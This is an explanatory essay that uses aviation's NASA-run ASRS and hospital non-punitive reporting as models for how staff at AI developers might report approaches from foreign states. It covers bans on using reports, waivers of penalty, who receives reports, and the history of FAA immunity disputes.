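# Non-punitive safety reporting in aviation and hospitals as a model for AI staff reporting foreign approaches

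## What non-punitive reporting is and what AI staff might have to report

Non-punitive reporting limits the punishment that an organisation or regulator can impose on people who report their own mistakes. Its purpose is to gather information about errors and near misses that only the pilots, nurses or mechanics involved saw. They are more likely to report what they know if they won't lose their licence or job for it. The best-known example is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run since 1976 with funding from the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. Hospitals borrowed the idea from aviation about two decades later.

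Companies that build advanced AI systems, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, have a related problem with foreign approaches. A foreign approach is an offer, request, pressure or threat from a foreign state, made openly or through a front, to get an employee's knowledge or system access. The employee is often the only person at the company who knows about it. An employee who has done nothing wrong may keep quiet to avoid suspicion, and one who has already taken money has a much stronger reason to keep quiet.

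### Why an organisation that punishes mistakes hears of fewer

Consider a pilot who drifts below the assigned altitude, notices, and climbs back. Suppose the penalty is a 30-day suspension and, if the pilot says nothing, there is a 1 in 20 chance that radar data will reveal the mistake. (Both numbers are invented.) A pilot who stays silent then faces an average of 1.5 days of suspension, compared with 30 for one who reports. A conscientious pilot might report anyway, but the regulator is asking for a large sacrifice, and it will mostly hear about mistakes that somebody else saw.

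When staff fear punishment for reporting errors, the organisation tends to hear only about the ones that ended badly. It loses the near misses, which it could have learned from without anyone being harmed. Its statistics also become less reliable, because a hospital ward with no reported errors may have careful staff or frightened ones.

Punishment gives people a reason not to fly drunk or skip a checklist to get home early, but it does much less to prevent slips, because nobody decides to misread a dial. The case for leniency is therefore strongest for honest error and weakens as conduct becomes more deliberate. This is why many hospitals have adopted "just culture", a policy that treats error and recklessness differently.

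### What the protections do

These schemes rely mainly on two protections, which people often confuse. A ban on use means that no one may use a report, or anything learned from it, as evidence against the person who filed it. A waiver of penalty is a promise not to punish a violation discovered some other way, provided the person reported it in time.

Under a ban on using the report, the regulator can't suspend the pilot because of it, but the radar data may still come to light, so the pilot's risk of suspension is the same as before. If the scheme also includes a waiver, the pilot isn't suspended even if the radar data comes to light.

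| Protection | Average suspension if the pilot stays silent | Average suspension if the pilot reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.5 days | 30 days |
| Ban on use | 1.5 days | 1.5 days |
| Ban on use and waiver of penalty | 1.5 days | 0 days |

A ban on using reports against pilots makes reporting safe, and a waiver of penalties gives them a selfish reason to report. With a waiver but no ban, a pilot would be protected if radar caught the violation, but their own report could be used against them. This reasoning assumes that pilots believe the promises. It also ignores embarrassment and paperwork, which are real deterrents when the promised benefit is a day and a half.

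Confidentiality and anonymity determine who knows the reporter's identity, but neither is a promise not to punish. In a confidential scheme, the body that takes in reports (the receiver) knows who the reporter is and does not tell, while in an anonymous scheme nobody knows. A manager who learns of a mistake from a security camera can punish the employee even if their confidential report never leaked. An employee whose name everybody knows can still be safe if the organisation has promised not to punish. Nobody can ask an anonymous reporter a follow-up question, and a person who can't show that they filed a report will struggle to claim a waiver for filing it. Many schemes therefore keep the name at first and later de-identify the report, which means removing the name and anything else that could show who filed the report or who is named in it.

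### How foreign states approach people

As of late 2026, public information about foreign approaches comes largely from government warnings, and most of the cases in them involve universities, chip experts and defence contractors. Much less is on record about the staff of AI developers, but the same methods could easily be used on them too.

One method is to offer paid work. The law firm Steptoe's 2026 summary of an FBI video describes foreign intelligence officers and their proxies using AI-generated personas and online consulting companies to approach Americans with what looks like ordinary business. They first ask for something harmless, such as a research paper or policy analysis, and later for classified data or company secrets. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center leads US efforts to detect and block foreign spying. Its 2025 bulletin for universities, *Safeguarding Academia*,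 describes a South Korean consulting firm that advertised for American semiconductor experts to work for unspecified clients at upwards of $300 an hour. The firm was a front for China's People's Liberation Army.

The slow escalation matters in designing a reporting scheme because there may be no single moment when the employee plainly crosses a line, and by the time a request looks wrong, the client already has a record of payments.

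Talent programmes, through which foreign governments organise or fund the recruitment of scientists and engineers, are more open. The same bulletin describes a Chinese recruitment centre that offered a materials expert at a US government laboratory subsidised housing, free education for family members and $550,000 a year in research funding. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center points out that association with such a programme is not in itself illegal, but hiding it can be. In 2021 a federal jury convicted Charles Lieber, a former chair of Harvard's chemistry department, of lying to federal authorities about his affiliation with China's Thousand Talents Program and failing to report income from a Chinese university. An AI employee who didn't tell an employer about such an affiliation may not have committed a crime, but faces a similar problem, because reporting the programme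 now means admitting to not having mentioned it earlier.

Evidence of pressure through relatives comes from a different setting. The bulletin describes a Chinese student at a music college in Boston who threatened a fellow student for posting fliers supporting democracy in China, and threatened to alert China's security services so that they could target the other student's family there. A court sentenced the perpetrator to nine months in prison in 2024. That case was about political speech, and the threat came from another student, not an official. It is an inference that a state would use the same pressure to get at AI research, but a plausible one, since the pressure works on anyone whose family lives within reach of that state's security services, whatever the state wants.

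Many approaches are hard to recognise. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) cites Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, who says that an approach to an executive may begin at a conference, over drinks or on a dating app, and rarely begins with a request for secrets. The warning signs he gives, such as a relationship that moves unusually fast or persistent questions about sensitive business, also fit many innocent friendships. The person making the approach may also pretend to be someone else. *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes campaigns in which hackers used false identities to contact US policy researchers and then tried to steal access to their cloud accounts. The targets did not work for AI developers, but one of the people the hackers impersonated was an Anthropic employee.

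Employees who are expected to be sure before they report an approach will report it late. Asking them to report every odd message reduces that delay but produces many reports about nothing, and the people running the scheme will have to treat those named in them decently.

### What the developers have done

The developers have mostly responded by hiring. The figures below are from the workforce data company Revelio Labs, as reported by Reuters and cited by Ma. They show how many people each company hired for counterintelligence roles each year, through mid-November for 2026.

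| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | no figure given | 9 | 22 |

Both companies more than doubled their hiring in a year, with most salaries in the field between $200,000 and $500,000. The job category is probably loosely defined. The vacancies Ma lists alongside these figures include a senior security investigator at OpenAI and a threat-intelligence engineer at Anthropic, and the Anthropic job may have little to do with colleagues who get strange messages. The figures are decent evidence of how worried the companies are, but weak evidence about whether an employee has anyone to talk to.

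In a filing with the US securities regulator before its November 2026 share listing, Anthropic warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). The company also said it expects people to keep applying for jobs under false identities. Constantin, relaying a Financial Times investigation, describes former intelligence officers at Anthropic in "internal risk" roles that involve watching the company's own staff, and turnstiles and "tented spaces" in OpenAI's offices.

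In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). They did not charge the engineer with espionage, theft of trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent, and the judge who granted bail in November said the government had no "spy story", as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

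Anthropic told the Financial Times that it runs strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring, and OpenAI said that it takes protecting its technology, data and people seriously. Neither statement mentions a duty to report an approach, a place to report it, or a promise to someone who comes forward late, though either company may have a rule that covers all of this. Governments impose rules on foreign contacts for people they have cleared to access classified information, but those rules don't cover an AI engineer without a clearance.

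Outside advice has the same gap. Steptoe tells companies to train employees to spot and report suspicious consulting requests, to set up clear internal escalation paths, and to consider working with law enforcement early. This is sensible advice for an employee who has just received an odd message, but it doesn't address one who replied months ago and has been taking payments since. The firm also notes that earlier in 2026 the Justice Department won its first conviction for stealing confidential AI technology to benefit a foreign adversary, so this employee has to consider prosecutors as well as managers.

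There is a similar gap in what companies can share with each other and with government. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts to rank what the field should do about AI security. Trusted systems for sharing threat intelligence and incident reports among AI labs, industry and government ranked second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage by other states. They argue that the labs face state threats too large for any single company to handle, which seems right. But companies can only share what they know, so an approach that an employee doesn't report never enters the system.

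### Four cases

Four invented cases cover most of the range.

An engineer gets a message from a consulting firm offering $300 for an hour's conversation about trends in AI training. The firm's website has little on it. The engineer ignores the message and forgets about it. The engineer has done nothing punishable and probably isn't keeping quiet out of fear. Reporting the message is a small chore with no obvious point. The company would still like to know about it, because the firm may have written to thirty colleagues, and one of them may have said yes.

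An AI researcher's parents, who live in another country, might mention by phone that two officials visited them and politely asked what the researcher works on and whether a visit home is planned. The researcher has broken no rule, but may expect that reporting the visit will cause them to lose access to a project or make managers look differently at everyone from that country. The researcher may also fear that the officials will find out about the report and retaliate against the parents. A ban on using the report against staff does not address that last fear, because the threat comes from the officials.

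**The paid consultancy.** An employee writes three short market reports for an online consultancy, without asking the company's permission, and earns a few thousand dollars. The fourth request is for details of how an unreleased model was trained, and the employee works out that the client is a front for a foreign state. This case is the closest of the four to the pilot's altitude mistake, because the employee did something careless, has noticed, and could limit the damage by speaking up. But here the client also knows about the payments and can exploit the employee's fear of the company by threatening to reveal them.

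**The handed-over file.** A stranger shows an employee photographs of their sister's house abroad and asks for one confidential document. The employee sends it. This is a serious breach and may be a crime, and because the employee did it knowingly, it is far from what aviation would call an honest error. The employee is also the victim of a threat, and the stranger will presumably ask for more documents. The company needs this report more than any of the others, but this employee has the most to lose by making it.

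A pilot who writes to ASRS about a wrong altitude is reporting a mistake that no adversary wanted the pilot to make. The engineer with the unanswered offer and the researcher with the worried parents would be reporting that they are targets. The other two would be reporting both that they are targets and that they have done wrong, perhaps before they know how much harm they have done. A scheme's designer has to work out what the scheme can promise all four, and the promise has to be in place before anyone knows which kind of report is coming.

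## Choosing who receives the reports

The designer of a reporting scheme first has to choose who will read the reports and know who wrote them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, initially took on that job itself, and pilots told it almost nothing. It then gave the job to NASA, which received 1,464 reports in the first three months.

### How NASA came to receive pilots' reports

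On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles Airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet before it was safe to do so. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), an anniversary issue of the ASRS newsletter, recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but nobody had a way to get a detailed warning to pilots elsewhere.

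The earlier crew flew for United Airlines and did report what had happened. *Nuclear-Power-Safety Reporting System* (Finlayson and Ims, 1983), a study of whether the US nuclear industry could copy ASRS, adds that United also told the FAA. Linda Connell, who directed ASRS until 2018, says in *Safety through confidentiality*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, that the FAA "didn't know what to do with the information". So the people who could have warned TWA's pilots already knew about the problem. An AI developer that discovers a fake consultancy and warns only its own staff would leave staff at other developers unwarned, as TWA's pilots were.

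In spring 1975 the FAA started its own reporting programme. Reynard's *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* explains that the agency promised not to discipline people who reported incidents promptly, except in cases such as crimes, accidents and reckless flying. Most aviation organisations opposed the programme anyway. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) traces some of their distrust to an earlier FAA study of near collisions in the air. People who had supplied information for that study believed that the FAA had refused to share the results and had manipulated or omitted data. The Air Line Pilots Association, the main pilots' union, told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive the reports.

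Accounts differ on how completely the programme failed. Connell told AOPA that the FAA had no reports after six months. Finlayson and Ims, who interviewed the FAA official responsible for ASRS, write that pilots filed "very few". "Very few" is probably the safer description, because they were writing eight years later and Connell was speaking more than forty years later. The FAA signed an agreement with NASA in August 1975, less than four months after launching its own programme.

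NASA studies flight but has no power over anyone's licence. The FAA asked the main organisations of pilots, aircraft owners and air traffic controllers for their support. They agreed to recommend the new system to their members after winning some changes, including that the database would not name airlines or the make and model of aircraft. ASRS opened on April 15, 1976.

### One report's path through NASA

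For example, a pilot who drifted below the assigned altitude and climbed back describes what happened on a short form, on paper or online. A detachable strip has the pilot's name and phone number.

When Finlayson and Ims studied the system, the first person at NASA to read each report was a lawyer and qualified pilot. The lawyer looked for signs of a crime or an accident, because NASA must forward those reports to the authorities with the name still attached. The lawyer did not look for breaches of the flying rules, and the FAA had agreed that NASA need not tell it about any that turned up. An altitude mistake, for example, therefore stays inside NASA. NASA deals first with reports of urgent dangers, such as a failed runway light.

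An analyst, often a retired pilot or controller, then studies the report and phones the pilot if anything is unclear. In 1979, according to Eisenbraun, about 16% of reports needed a call, and the analysts reached about 70% of those reporters. A pilot may write only that the crew misheard an instruction, and the analyst may have to call to learn that two flights with similar call signs were on the same frequency.

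Once the analyst has no more questions, NASA stamps the identification strip with the date and sends it back to the pilot as a receipt. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA keeps no copy of the strip, except for reports of accidents and crimes. The analyst also deletes identifying details from the text, including airline names and aircraft numbers. In the public database, the airport often appears as "ZZZ". The pilot holds the only proof of having filed the report, and can show it to the FAA to claim a waiver of penalty. NASA couldn't reveal the pilot's name even if a court ordered it to, because the name is no longer in its files.

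The early staff took care that nobody could use their records to trace a report to the person who sent it. *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976) describes a log that held only the strips' serial numbers and the dates the strips arrived and left. Those serial numbers were unrelated to the numbers on the stored reports.

The pilot gets the strip in the post along with two blank forms, a letter of thanks and the latest newsletter, according to Reynard, who directed ASRS before Connell. He says analysts were also encouraged to add a personal note. He thought few things were as frustrating as volunteering your own experience to a government body that had asked for it and hearing nothing back.

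The rest of the report goes into a database that researchers can search for patterns. Connell told AOPA that the public can read about 7% of reports online. When a report describes a hazard that can be removed, NASA sends an alert to whoever can remove it. It sent 36 alerts in February 2026 and has sent more than 8,150 since 1976, but it can't order anyone to act on them. In one case, pilots reported that mirrors at a solar power plant in the California desert were blinding them, and NASA issued an alert. The state's energy commission also heard about the problem. The plant's operators eventually repositioned the mirrors, and complaints declined.

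ASRS has received more than 2.3 million reports. NASA says ASRS generally gets over 10,000 a month, though the figure for February 2026 was lower. The table shows approximate monthly averages based on counts from Billings and colleagues, Eisenbraun, *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997), AOPA and NASA.

| Period | Reports a month |
| --- | --- |
| April to July 1976 | 490 |
| Late 1970s | 460 |
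| 1997 | 2,700 |
| 2017 | 7,900 |
| February 2026 | 8,800 |

The system received many reports from the start, and the number then stayed about the same for years. It is hard to tell whether the later growth reflects trust, because airlines can now send NASA copies of reports from their own internal programmes, so some pilots contribute without choosing to write to NASA. The growth has also strained the staff. Connell said the budget had been flat since 1997, while the number of reports had roughly tripled.

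### Why pilots trusted NASA

The closest aviation has come to testing how the choice of recipient affects reporting is the move from the FAA to NASA. The FAA had already offered anonymity and a limited waiver of penalties in 1975, but pilots didn't believe it would keep those promises. The formal promises stayed much the same when NASA began receiving the reports.

It wasn't a clean experiment, though, because the pilots' organisations, which had opposed the FAA's programme, now urged their members to use NASA's. They also got seats on an advisory committee, along with the FAA and the Defense Department, and the president of the business aviation association chaired it. In 1979, when the head of the FAA announced that the waiver would end, the committee's members fought the plan and helped to negotiate a compromise. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*, written about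 2002, credits the committee's members with most of the system's acceptance among pilots. By then NASA was meeting the committee twice a year and showing its members proposed changes before making them.

This matters for AI developers because most of their staff have no union or professional body to play the same part. Even a perfectly independent receiver could get few reports if nobody employees already trust will vouch for it. Elected staff representatives might be able to do this, particularly if some come from the countries where approaches to relatives are most likely. They would need to help write the rules, as the pilots' organisations did, because an endorsement from people who had no say in them would be worth little.

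NASA also has a strong record of protecting confidentiality. The FAA stated in 2021 that there had been no breach under NASA's management. The FAA is a party to the scheme, so its statement is not independent evidence. But a security group within the advisory committee is responsible for checking that NASA protects reporters' names, and a pilots' union that learned of a leak would have had good reason to publicise it. *ASRS*, an article in *Flying* magazine from about 2006, mentions secure phones, locked safes and bonded couriers.

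That record can't be why pilots trusted NASA in the first place. Billings and colleagues found that about 99% of the people who reported in the first three months gave their names, before NASA had any record. A good record probably keeps a scheme going once others have vouched for it. This is mildly encouraging for a new receiver at an AI developer, which would also have to start without one. But the receiver would find it much harder to survive a leak in its first year than in its thirtieth.

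Pilots could also see that reporting changed things. In the reporting program's first three months, NASA sent out 130 alerts, and by mid-August 1976 it had received replies to 108 of them. Seventy replies described action on the problem, but in 19 of those cases work had begun before the alert arrived, so the alerts prompted action in at most 51 cases. NASA also says the reports contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which limits crews to essential tasks and conversation during critical parts of a flight.

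People disagree about how much of this the FAA would have discovered anyway. Langhorne Bond, who ran the FAA in 1979, told Congress that the agency already knew about most of the problems ASRS identified. Three years later the advisory committee surveyed people who received ASRS publications, and most said they couldn't get the information anywhere else. Neither side was neutral, and NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. But seeing someone repaint a runway marking may be enough for the pilot who complained about it to trust the system.

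A receiver of reports on foreign approaches will find it harder to show staff what their reports achieve. It could warn staff about a fake consultancy by name, but it could rarely announce that it had caught an intelligence officer. A researcher who reports that officials visited their parents may never hear what came of the report.

### Copies outside aviation

Other industries have borrowed the design, and in two cases NASA itself became the receiver of the reports. One is the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS), which NASA runs for railways with the Federal Railroad Administration. NASA's anniversary issue presents C3RS as a sign that ASRS is widely admired, but gives no figures on how many railway workers report or whether accidents have fallen.

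The hospital version began when the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large public health system, asked NASA for help. In *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*, Connell describes a May 2000 agreement under which NASA would build a copy of ASRS for the department's medical staff, called the Patient Safety Reporting System. A federal statute protects the department's data from disclosure in lawsuits, a legal advantage that most private companies lack. Connell expected the new system to complement the department's own patient safety work, so staff could report outside their organisation as well as inside it. She wrote that reports were arriving and were useful, but she was involved in the project, and her early account gave no count of reports or measure of harm avoided.

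So the railway and hospital copies are good evidence that other industries can adopt NASA's procedures, but weak evidence that the procedures work as well there. The Health Care Blog's *Another Look* (2009) accepts that ASRS was central to airline safety and praises other lessons from aviation, such as checklists, but calls hospitals' "unquestioning embrace" of incident reporting a mistake.

The closest precedent for reporting foreign approaches comes from ASRS itself. Connell writes that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, growing numbers of people used the system to report security incidents. NASA studied these reports, found them extremely sensitive, and concluded that they needed different methods of analysis. It proposed a separate system that would keep the basic design but probably add stronger protections for reporters. The same reasoning applies to AI developers. Unlike an account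 of an altitude mistake, which helps other pilots, a published account of a recruitment attempt could also help the recruiter by revealing which approaches had been noticed. An ordinary safety hotline is therefore a poor place for these reports unless it can handle some of them separately.

### Who could receive reports from AI staff

Pilots feared the FAA because it could suspend their licences. An AI engineer has no such licence, and the employer controls most of what the engineer could lose: the job, access to a project, perhaps sponsorship for a work visa. Prosecutors get involved only in serious cases. Finlayson and Ims noticed a similar difference in nuclear power, where the regulator usually penalised the power companies and rarely the individual operators, so an operator who admitted a mistake had more reason to worry about the plant's management. Finlayson and Ims recommended a receiver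 independent of both the regulator and the industry. AI staff also have reason to worry about both the authorities and their employer.

The engineer who ignored a $300 offer would most obviously report it to the company's own security team. The team can find out within hours whether the same firm wrote to other employees, block its messages and warn everyone. It can also check what a compromised account has opened, which no outsider could do without the company's help. But the team works for the people who decide whom to dismiss. Even if it promised to keep a report from the employee's manager, senior management could order it to hand over the name. Some of its members may also be employed to watch staff, as Constantin reports of the former intelligence officers at Anthropic. The employee who took money from a front company would feel much the same about reporting to this team as pilots in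 1975 felt about reporting to the FAA.

The company may also keep quiet about what it learns. NASA's paper of about 2002 warns that an organisation running its own scheme may be tempted to suppress information that makes it look bad or helps its competitors. An AI developer would be reluctant to tell customers and shareholders that a foreign state had reached one of its researchers. Airlines have reduced these problems by giving the union and the FAA a say in what happens to reports, but AI developers would first have to find someone to take the union's place.

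An ombudsperson is a neutral official who hears employees' concerns outside the normal management chain. The ombudsperson can promise to keep an employee's name from managers, and can talk with the employee before they have committed to anything, which the security team can't do convincingly. For example, the ombudsperson could ask the company, without naming anyone, how it would treat a person who had sold a few harmless market reports to a client that turned out to be a front. The employee could then decide whether to come forward. Staff may still doubt an ombudsperson paid by the company, and they would be right to ask what happens if a court demands the name, since the ombudsperson may not be able to honestly promise to withhold it.

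An outside lawyer hired by the company to receive reports often protects employees less than they might expect. The lawyer's client is normally the company, which can decide to disclose what an employee said. A careful lawyer will explain this at the start, which won't reassure employees. The company could instead pay for a lawyer whose client is the employee. Conversations about past conduct would then generally be privileged, so the lawyer could not reveal them without the employee's consent. That is probably the strongest promise of confidentiality available to the employee who handed over a confidential file under threat. But the company would learn only what the employee agrees to release, and the lawyer may well advise saying nothing.

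A body shared by several developers would be most like NASA. It would have no say over anyone's job, and it could notice that the same consultancy had written to people at three companies, which none of the three could see alone. Flight 514 exposed the same problem in aviation. A shared body would also help developers share threat information, as Gekker and colleagues urge. Developers would presumably have to fund it, but that need not ruin it, since the FAA pays for ASRS. How reports reach the body matters more than who funds it, and AI staff would need to write to it directly. The nuclear industry had a shared body, and Finlayson and Ims objected to a plan that would have sent reports through a plant's managers first. They expected each manager to play down awkward facts, and they noted that the plan offered reporters neither anonymity nor immunity.

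The shared body's hardest problem would be hiding who wrote to it. ASRS covers tens of thousands of flights a day, so a report about a missed altitude could have come from almost anyone. In 1983 the US had 75 working nuclear plants, each with the same operators day after day, and Finlayson and Ims thought readers could often guess who had written a report. They suggested removing the names of the plant and its owner as well as the reporter's. Reports from AI developers would raise a similar problem, since the description "a researcher who trains large models and has parents in country X" may fit only three people, or even one. The body could safely tell other companies about the $300 offer, because the firm probably sent many like it. It might be able to pass on almost nothing about the visit to relatives except that such visits were happening.

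The receiver would also need its secrecy to hold up in court. A federal regulation bars the FAA from using ASRS reports against pilots, and a statute protected reports to the Veterans Affairs system. A private body would have only its contracts with the developers, which would not bind a prosecutor or someone suing a developer. Destroying names quickly, as NASA does, would help, but the receiver may need to stay in touch with a reporter for months. A pilot's mistake is usually over by the time the report arrives, whereas a foreign client may write again. The receiver could give each reporter a code for further messages and delete the name, though some reporters would lose the code or stop replying.

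Unlike any of these receivers, a law enforcement agency such as the FBI can trace the people behind a front company, connect an approach at an AI developer with one at a university, and arrest someone. But it is also the hardest receiver to confess to. An agent may be sympathetic, but prosecutors decide whether to bring charges. An employee on a visa may wonder who else in government will see the file, and the researcher with relatives abroad may fear that contact with the FBI will make things worse for those relatives.

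The receiver could still be a government agency, since NASA is one. A research or standards agency with no investigators might earn the same trust if the law forbade other agencies from asking it for names. Naming the agency in the rules could also help. Connell told AOPA that the ASRS rules name NASA as the receiver rather than "some third party", and that this helped build trust because pilots knew who would read their reports. A standards agency would still have to pass its warnings to someone who could act on them, as NASA does, and it would probably take years to set up.

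A developer that wants something sooner could combine its security team with an independent ombudsperson and paid lawyers for employees who need them, then move the ombudsperson's work to a shared body if one appears. The ombudsperson should take both awkward reports and innocent ones, such as reports of ignored messages or odd conversations at conferences, even though the security team could deal with the innocent ones faster. If the ombudsperson took only awkward reports, anyone seen talking to them would look guilty. Connell estimated that about 42% of ASRS reports have nothing to do with broken rules, so a pilot who files one isn't admitting to anything.

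## Deciding what to promise the reporter

Even if the receiver keeps a pilot's name secret, a radar recording of the flight may still reveal the mistake, so the designer also has to decide what happens to people whose mistakes are discovered some other way after they report them. The FAA promises people who use ASRS not to use their reports against them and to waive the penalty. These promises have different conditions, so a pilot can lose the waiver while the FAA is still barred from using the report.

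### What the FAA promises pilots

The ban is a federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.25. It stops the FAA from using ASRS reports, "or information derived therefrom", in any enforcement action, except when the information concerns an accident or a crime. Without the phrase about derived information, an inspector who somehow read a pilot's account could pull the radar recording for that flight and build a case on the recording alone.

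The waiver is in an advisory circular, a policy document without the force of law. The FAA regards filing a report as a sign of "a constructive attitude". It may still make a formal finding that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence if they meet its conditions. The main conditions are that the violation was not deliberate, that the FAA has made no such finding against the pilot in the previous five years, and that the pilot can prove they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they became aware of it or should have.

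Suppose air traffic control clears a pilot to 10,000 feet and the pilot drifts up to 10,400 before noticing. Radar records the drift, and the controller tells the pilot at once that there may have been a violation. The hypothetical penalty is again a 30-day suspension.

If the pilot files on day 8, the FAA can still investigate using the radar data and find a violation. It then proposes a 30-day suspension, the pilot produces the dated strip from NASA, and the suspension doesn't take effect. If the pilot files on day 12, the FAA still can't use the report, but the pilot serves the suspension.

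| | Files on day 8 | Files on day 12 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can the FAA use the report? | No | No |
| Can the FAA find a violation from radar data? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the finding go on the pilot's record? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the pilot serve the suspension? | No | Yes |

The controller's warning doesn't take away the pilot's waiver. A lawyer for the pilots' association explains in AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports* that the waiver applies even when the FAA already knew about the mistake from someone else. The lawyer adds that the finding stays on the pilot's record. A pilot who drifts again three years later therefore won't get a second waiver, however promptly they report. But a pilot whose mistakes never reach the FAA has no findings and can file as many reports as they like.

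Neither promise binds the pilot's employer. An airline that learns of the drift from its own flight data could discipline or dismiss the pilot, and the FAA lists "action taken by an employer" among the factors it weighs when choosing a penalty. Pilots can accept this gap partly because the regulator controls the licence they need to work anywhere. If an AI developer copied the promises word for word, they would not protect its staff from the developer, because they cover only penalties from an aviation regulator.

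### Promises that restrain employers

The railway version of ASRS goes further. According to NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing about its reporting systems, people who report are entitled to protection from fines, action against their licences, and action by their employer. The protection from employers depends on an agreement that each railway company had to sign with the Federal Railroad Administration.

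The European Union protects reporters by law. Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, covers reports of safety events across civil aviation. Article 16 forbids employers to subject the reporter, or colleagues named in the report, to "any prejudice" on the basis of what the reporter supplied. Governments also may not bring proceedings over inadvertent violations that they know about only because someone reported them, although national criminal law takes priority. There are exceptions for serious misconduct.

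The European protection bans using a report against the person who filed it, but it doesn't waive punishment for the event itself. If a European pilot reports the drift to 10,400 feet, the airline can't punish the pilot based on the report, but the wording appears to leave it free to act on its own flight data. European law makes many of these reports compulsory, so there is less need to reward people for filing them. A voluntary scheme that copied the European protection would need to add a waiver.

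The regulation deals better than the American system with employers who break their word. Every aviation organisation must consult its staff representatives and then adopt internal rules explaining how it will protect reporters. Every member state must name a body to which employees can complain and set penalties for violations, and employers may not punish employees for complaining. An AI developer could write such rules and consult its staff without waiting for a law. Creating an outside body with the power to penalise the developer would be harder, but the developer could agree in its employment contracts to let an independent arbitrator decide whether it had retaliated.

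It isn't clear how much the European protections for reporters have increased reporting. In its *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021), the European Commission counted just over 200,000 reports in 2015 and 291,458 in 2019, a faster rise than growth in air traffic would predict. But the regulation also widened the range of events people had to report, which would have raised the count even if nobody felt safer reporting. In a companion report to the EU's legislators, the Commission acknowledged difficulties in putting the protections into practice.

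### What happened when the FAA withdrew immunity

American history offers better evidence, because the FAA has twice tried to take immunity away. From 1968 to 1971 it ran a programme for reporting near misses between aircraft and promised participants immunity. Eisenbraun, citing testimony to Congress, writes that the FAA revoked the immunity after about a year. The number of reports fell dramatically, and the FAA abandoned the programme because it was learning nothing useful from the few it still received.

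The timing suggests that immunity mattered. But Eisenbraun gives no figures, and the witnesses who gave this account were trying to save the ASRS waiver. Distrust of how the FAA handled near-miss data would also have discouraged reporting, with or without immunity. The failure of the FAA's own programme in 1975 suggests that a waiver is not enough if pilots distrust the body offering it.

The second attempt came in 1979. The original ASRS waiver was much broader than today's. One report protected everyone involved in an incident, whoever filed it, as long as it reached NASA within five days, or within 15 if the reporter sent a short notice in the first five. The FAA had 45 days to ask NASA whether anyone had reported the incident. If someone had, or if the FAA didn't ask in time, it dropped the case.

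In March 1979 Langhorne Bond, who ran the FAA, announced that the agency would end the waiver and keep the ban. He argued that "freedom from self-incrimination is one thing and freedom from accountability is quite another." Bond told Congress that the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and that the waiver had blocked another 116, about a quarter of all the cases. Enforcement against airlines and their staff had fallen by 22% while traffic grew. He also said that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

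The FAA also argued that NASA had proved it could keep names secret, so pilots no longer needed a waiver to report safely. But ending the waiver would have removed the incentive to report for pilots whom radar had already caught, and those pilots may know exactly why their mistakes happened.

John Winant, who chaired the ASRS advisory committee, replied with figures from NASA's records, which showed a matching report for only 175 of about 3,300 FAA queries reviewed. The waiver didn't apply to 21 of those 175 cases, because the pilot had acted deliberately or for some similar reason, but FAA staff had apparently dropped them because they didn't know the rules. Representative John Burton, whose subcommittee held the hearings, found that about 28% of the blocked actions had failed because the FAA did not or could not query NASA within 45 days, and he attributed another 40% to faults in the FAA's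 equipment or procedures. If both percentages refer to Bond's 116 cases, the waiver itself was responsible for about 37 of them over two years.

Bond's quarter and Winant's 5% conflict less than they seem to, because Bond counted airline pilots, while Winant seems to have counted queries about anyone who flew. The advisory committee had found that few people other than professional pilots and controllers knew much about ASRS. Airline pilots probably used the waiver heavily, and private pilots hardly at all.

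The dispute also showed how easily people misunderstand these promises. The president of the 30,000-member Air Line Pilots Association responded to Bond's plan by warning that nobody would give detailed information and then let the FAA "build a case" with it. But Bond had proposed to keep the ban, so the FAA couldn't have done that. If the head of the main pilots' union confused the ban with the waiver, an AI engineer with something to hide will probably confuse such promises too. A developer should explain each promise with an example.

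Bond and the advisory committee eventually compromised. The new, narrower waiver protected only the person who filed the report, and that person had to prove they had filed it. A pilot with an earlier violation on record couldn't use it. Reporters had 10 days to file instead of five. The FAA would now complete its investigation and could make a finding even when it imposed no penalty. The ban became firmer because it went into the federal regulations.

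### Did the narrower waiver reduce reporting?

*The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* gives a figure of 32,000 reports a year for 1997, about six times the number in the late 1970s. Online filing can't explain this growth, because people had to mail their reports to NASA until late 2006, according to AIN's *ASRS Reports Can Be Filed Electronically* (2006).

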